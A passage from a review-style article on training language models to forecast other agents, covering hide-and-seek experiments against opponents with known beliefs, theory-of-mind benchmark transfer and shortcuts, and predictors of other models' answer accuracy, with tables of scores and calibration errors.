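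Training on rewards can also teach an orchestrator to delegate poorly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes orchestrators that learn to send nearly every task to one sub-agent that is slightly better than average. Because of the selective labels problem, the orchestrator then doesn't learn what the other sub-agents do well.

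### Learning to win at hide-and-seek

To measure prediction separately from winning, researchers need opponents whose beliefs they know exactly. Xie, Zhao and Wilson built such opponents in *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026) for a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose a place at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

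Some opponents followed simple rules. The most sophisticated training opponent, called ToM2, modeled how the other player learns. Because these opponents are programs, the researchers could read off, before every round, how likely the opponent was to choose each place and how likely it estimated the language model was to choose each place.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised learning on 9,600 decisions. Each label was the choice that would have won that round, given what the opponent did. They also trained models by reinforcement learning. The table shows average points per 50-round match.

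| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ToM2 | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Supervised, on actions | ToM2 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Supervised, on actions | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Qwen could have made its large gain against ToM2 just by becoming harder to predict, without learning anything about its opponent. A player who flips a coin every round wins half the rounds on average against anyone. Before training, Qwen won only about 36%, so ToM2 must have been exploiting some pattern in its choices. After training, Qwen won 52% as seeker and 49% as hider. As hider against GPT-5.4, which wasn't among its training opponents, the trained model was as exploitable as the untrained model had been against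 ToM2.

The high scores after reinforcement learning came against an opponent that repeats its choice after winning a round and switches after losing one. A player can beat it every time by looking at the last round, without considering what it believes. An untrained Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 48 out of a possible 50 against it in one role. The trained model did about as well as a coin-flipper against ToM2 and much worse against GPT-5.4. (The researchers had no matching scores from before the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of any score it caused.)

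Nearly half of the reward in this run was for correctly predicting the opponent's next choice, rather than for winning, and almost all the rest was for naming the right reply and then playing it. A model can still earn a reward for the correct choice without an accurate probability, because a player should make the same reply whether the opponent has a 51% or a 99% chance of hiding on the left.

Xie and colleagues then tested what a model had learned from supervised training to write out the opponent's type and next choice before its own. On six recorded ten-round matches, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had a root-mean-square error (the measure used for all errors below) of 13 percentage points, compared with 10 for always answering 50%. The error in its confidence about the opponent's next choice was 36 points, better than the untrained model's 41 but much worse than the 23 from always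 answering 50%. Six matches is a small sample, and the questions had a different format from live play. Still, this model had also improved its live scores against ToM2, so it played better without making accurate estimates.

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same question open for models trained on conversations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by having it play every participant in a conversation, with GPT-5 scoring each one at the end. The trained model got higher marks than the original for persuasion and seeking compromise. Those marks measure how the model talks to a partner, not whether it judges the partner correctly.

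### Training on the opponent's probabilities

Training the estimate directly worked much better, as long as the model knew who it was facing. Xie and colleagues used 240 ten-round matches to train Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability of the opponent's next choice, given the match history and the opponent's type and settings. On new matches, its typical error fell from 28 points to 10, compared with 24 for always answering 50%.

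Removing the opponent's type and settings from the prompt raised the typical error from 11 points to 23 on another set of matches. The model had learned how to predict a known kind of opponent but was poor at working out which kind it faced. A delegator would have the same weakness if it could predict the performance of "a small model from this family" but not that of a partner it knew only from past results.

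The researchers fixed part of this by training two copies for another 200 steps on the same examples. One copy always received the opponent's type and settings, and the other received them only half the time.

| Further training | Error when told the type | Error from history alone |
|---|---|---|
| Type always given | 9.6 points | 22.2 points |
| Type withheld half the time | 9.4 points | 18.3 points |

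Withholding the opponent's type during training reduced mean squared error on the history-only test by 32% and did not visibly worsen forecasts when the model was given the type. Forecasts improved for the two opponents that model other players but got worse for the simplest learner, ToM0. For ToM2, the improved forecasts still weren't clearly better than always forecasting 50%. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since a few rounds of play can fit several types of opponent.

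This experiment was easier than learning from real outcomes in two ways. The labels were the opponent's true probabilities, whereas a delegator sees only whether a task passed or failed. If the true probability is 60%, each pass-or-fail label is off by 40 or 60 percentage points, so a model needs many of them to average out the noise. The matches were also recordings, so the forecasts never affected what the opponent did next. The researchers didn't test whether the better forecaster would also win more live games.

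Rewarding a model with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that it learns to forecast well either. In a separate reinforcement learning run, Xie and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for stating probabilities close to the true ones. After 120 updates, its choices followed from its stated forecasts more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were worse than always saying 50% and tended to be higher when the true probability was lower. The training matches came from an earlier version of the model and might not have resembled the ones it later played, though the researchers don't claim that this caused the poor forecasts.

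### Using a belief and inferring one

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so Xie and colleagues also ran related tests on GPT-5.4, without training it. When they gave it the exact rules the opponent used to update its beliefs, GPT-5.4's forecasts were within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth in 52 of 54 cases, so it could do the calculations. When it had only the history, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were off by 16 points, while always answering 50% would have been off by 11. Asking it to state those beliefs before forecasting the opponent's choice didn't reliably improve the forecast.

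The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 used. A program trained on other matches against these kinds of opponents forecast the next choice from the same histories with a typical error of 14 points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4. The program had the advantage of training that showed how such opponents usually behave, which is what training on outcomes is supposed to teach.

In another test, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the correct one. The model then picked the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. Beliefs taken from other matches didn't produce this gain, so the content of the belief mattered. But the best action is easy to work out from a correct belief. If a seeker expects to find the hider on the left, it will probably look left, so the hider should go right. Even so, the result suggests that GPT-5.4's main difficulty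 was inferring the belief, which fits the earlier evidence that newer models are better at acting on estimates than at forming them.

### Rewarding correct answers about other minds

Another approach is to train models on stories about what people know and believe, in the hope that they learn a general ability to reason about others. Sarangi and Salam tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (July 2025). They trained models on every combination of three question collections, rewarding correct answers, and then tested them on a fourth, OpenToM.

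Scores rose sharply on familiar kinds of questions, with accuracy on FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, going from 27% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 57% and 62%, close to the untrained model's 59%. The skill didn't even carry over to a new question format, as training on yes-or-no questions about the FANToM conversations made the model no better at listing which characters knew a given fact.

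Hi-ToM questions range from what one character thinks to what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks, and they should get harder with each added character. But after training on questions with one to three levels, the model's accuracy rose with each level, from 73% to 78% to 87%, and reached 94% on four-level questions, which were not in its training. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting patterns in how the stories were built.

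A year later, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified such a pattern in Hi-ToM. The answer is usually where the object was when the first character named in the question left the scene. Applying that rule alone correctly answers 99% of the three- and four-level questions, without considering what anyone else thinks. They found shortcuts in four of the eight collections they examined, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training.

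Sarangi and Salam tested only one model, so they couldn't show that a larger one would do better, although the 2025 title attributes the failure to small models. Zhong and colleagues used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but trained it on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts. Its accuracy on a different collection, ToMATO, rose from 67.5% to 70.4%. A model trained only on first-level OpenToM questions answered 74% of second-level ones correctly, compared with 46% before training. So a model of this size can learn something that transfers, and poor training data explains at least part of the earlier failure.

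The transfer is still modest. A larger gain, from 62% to 71%, came on ExploreToM, one of the collections in which Zhong and colleagues had found shortcuts. The training method also mattered. A model trained to copy correct answers, without first reasoning, fell to 57% on ToMATO. Like the classic test with Maxi's chocolate, these questions concern what characters think, not how capable they are.

### Learning from other models' records

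The most direct evidence about capability comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose experiments with graded examples in the prompt produced a moderate improvement. They also trained models on such records. Their main predictor, Qwen3-8B, learned from the right and wrong answers that eight language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave to thousands of general-knowledge questions. Given a question, the target model's name and its answer, the predictor learned to estimate the probability that the answer was right. It was trained with the logarithmic score, which directly rewards accurate probabilities. Every target had answered every question, so the training data did not have the selective labels that a real delegator would face.

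On new questions, the predictor's calibration error was between 1 and 3 percentage points for all eight targets. Its AUROC for predicting Gemma 3 27B was 0.87, while Gemma's own confidence in its answers had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 20 percentage points.

The predictor also worked for two models that weren't in its training data.

| Target and predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
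|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, predictor trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 1.7 points |
| Phi-3-mini, predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record | 0.853 | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B, predictor trained on eight other models | 0.877 | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B, predictor trained on Qwen3-32B's own record | 0.876 | 2.2 points |

The predictor transferred less well to a different set of questions. On trivia questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration error rose to 10.5 points. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 3 points.

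The predictor could see the answer it was judging, as Qwen3-32B could in the earlier experiments, but a delegator can't see the answer when it decides. Xiao and colleagues also trained predictors that saw only the question. The table gives these predictors' AUROC for two large models predicting themselves and each other.

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
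| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting both Qwen and Llama. Tests with other models also showed no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself.

Forecasting without the answer is harder. If we count each forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, Qwen correctly predicted its own result 83.1% of the time. It answers about 83.5% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. The AUROC shows that its probabilities carried some information about which questions it would get right, but they rarely fell below 50%.

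### Does training remove projection?

Training on outcome records can correct the overall level of an estimate that a model bases on its own ability. Llama 3 70B answers about 78% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B about 84%. After training, Llama's forecasts for Qwen had a calibration error of 2.7 points, so its average forecast was within 2.7 points of Qwen's success rate on the test questions. If Llama had given its own success rate as the forecast, it would have been about 5 points too low.

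It is harder to tell whether a trained predictor still relies on its own strengths and weaknesses when it judges individual questions. Its lack of an advantage in predicting itself suggests that it uses information any model could get from the question, but projecting its own abilities onto other models could produce the same result if the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. A predictor whose results match the target's on 80% of questions would be right 80% of the time just by assuming that the target's results match its own.

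Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) found about that much agreement among three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 80% on factual questions and 75% on mathematics. They trained linear probes on a model's internal activity as it read a question to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Across all the questions, probes of other models usually did about as well as probes of the target itself, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

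When the comparison was limited to questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes of the target had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions and none on mathematics. The factual result suggests that a model has some information of its own about which facts it can recall.

All the probes did badly on these questions, which matters more for projection. In a version of the test that also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the published differences imply that the best probes of other models had an AUROC of roughly 0.48 to 0.56 on factual questions. Probes of the three original targets themselves reached only about 0.50 to 0.57. A probe that only reproduced the other model's successes would score far below 0.5, because the two models' results are always opposite on these questions, while one that captured the target's particular weaknesses would score well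 above 0.5. The scores fit neither pure projection nor much information specific to the target, and suggest that most of the probes' success on the full set came from detecting questions that are hard for all the models.

Xiao and colleagues' predictor may also have learned mostly to judge answers, whichever model gave them. In a version that saw only the question and the option the target had chosen, removing the target's name from training lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. This helps explain why the predictor worked for unfamiliar models, but it also makes those results weak evidence that it learned what sets one model apart from another.
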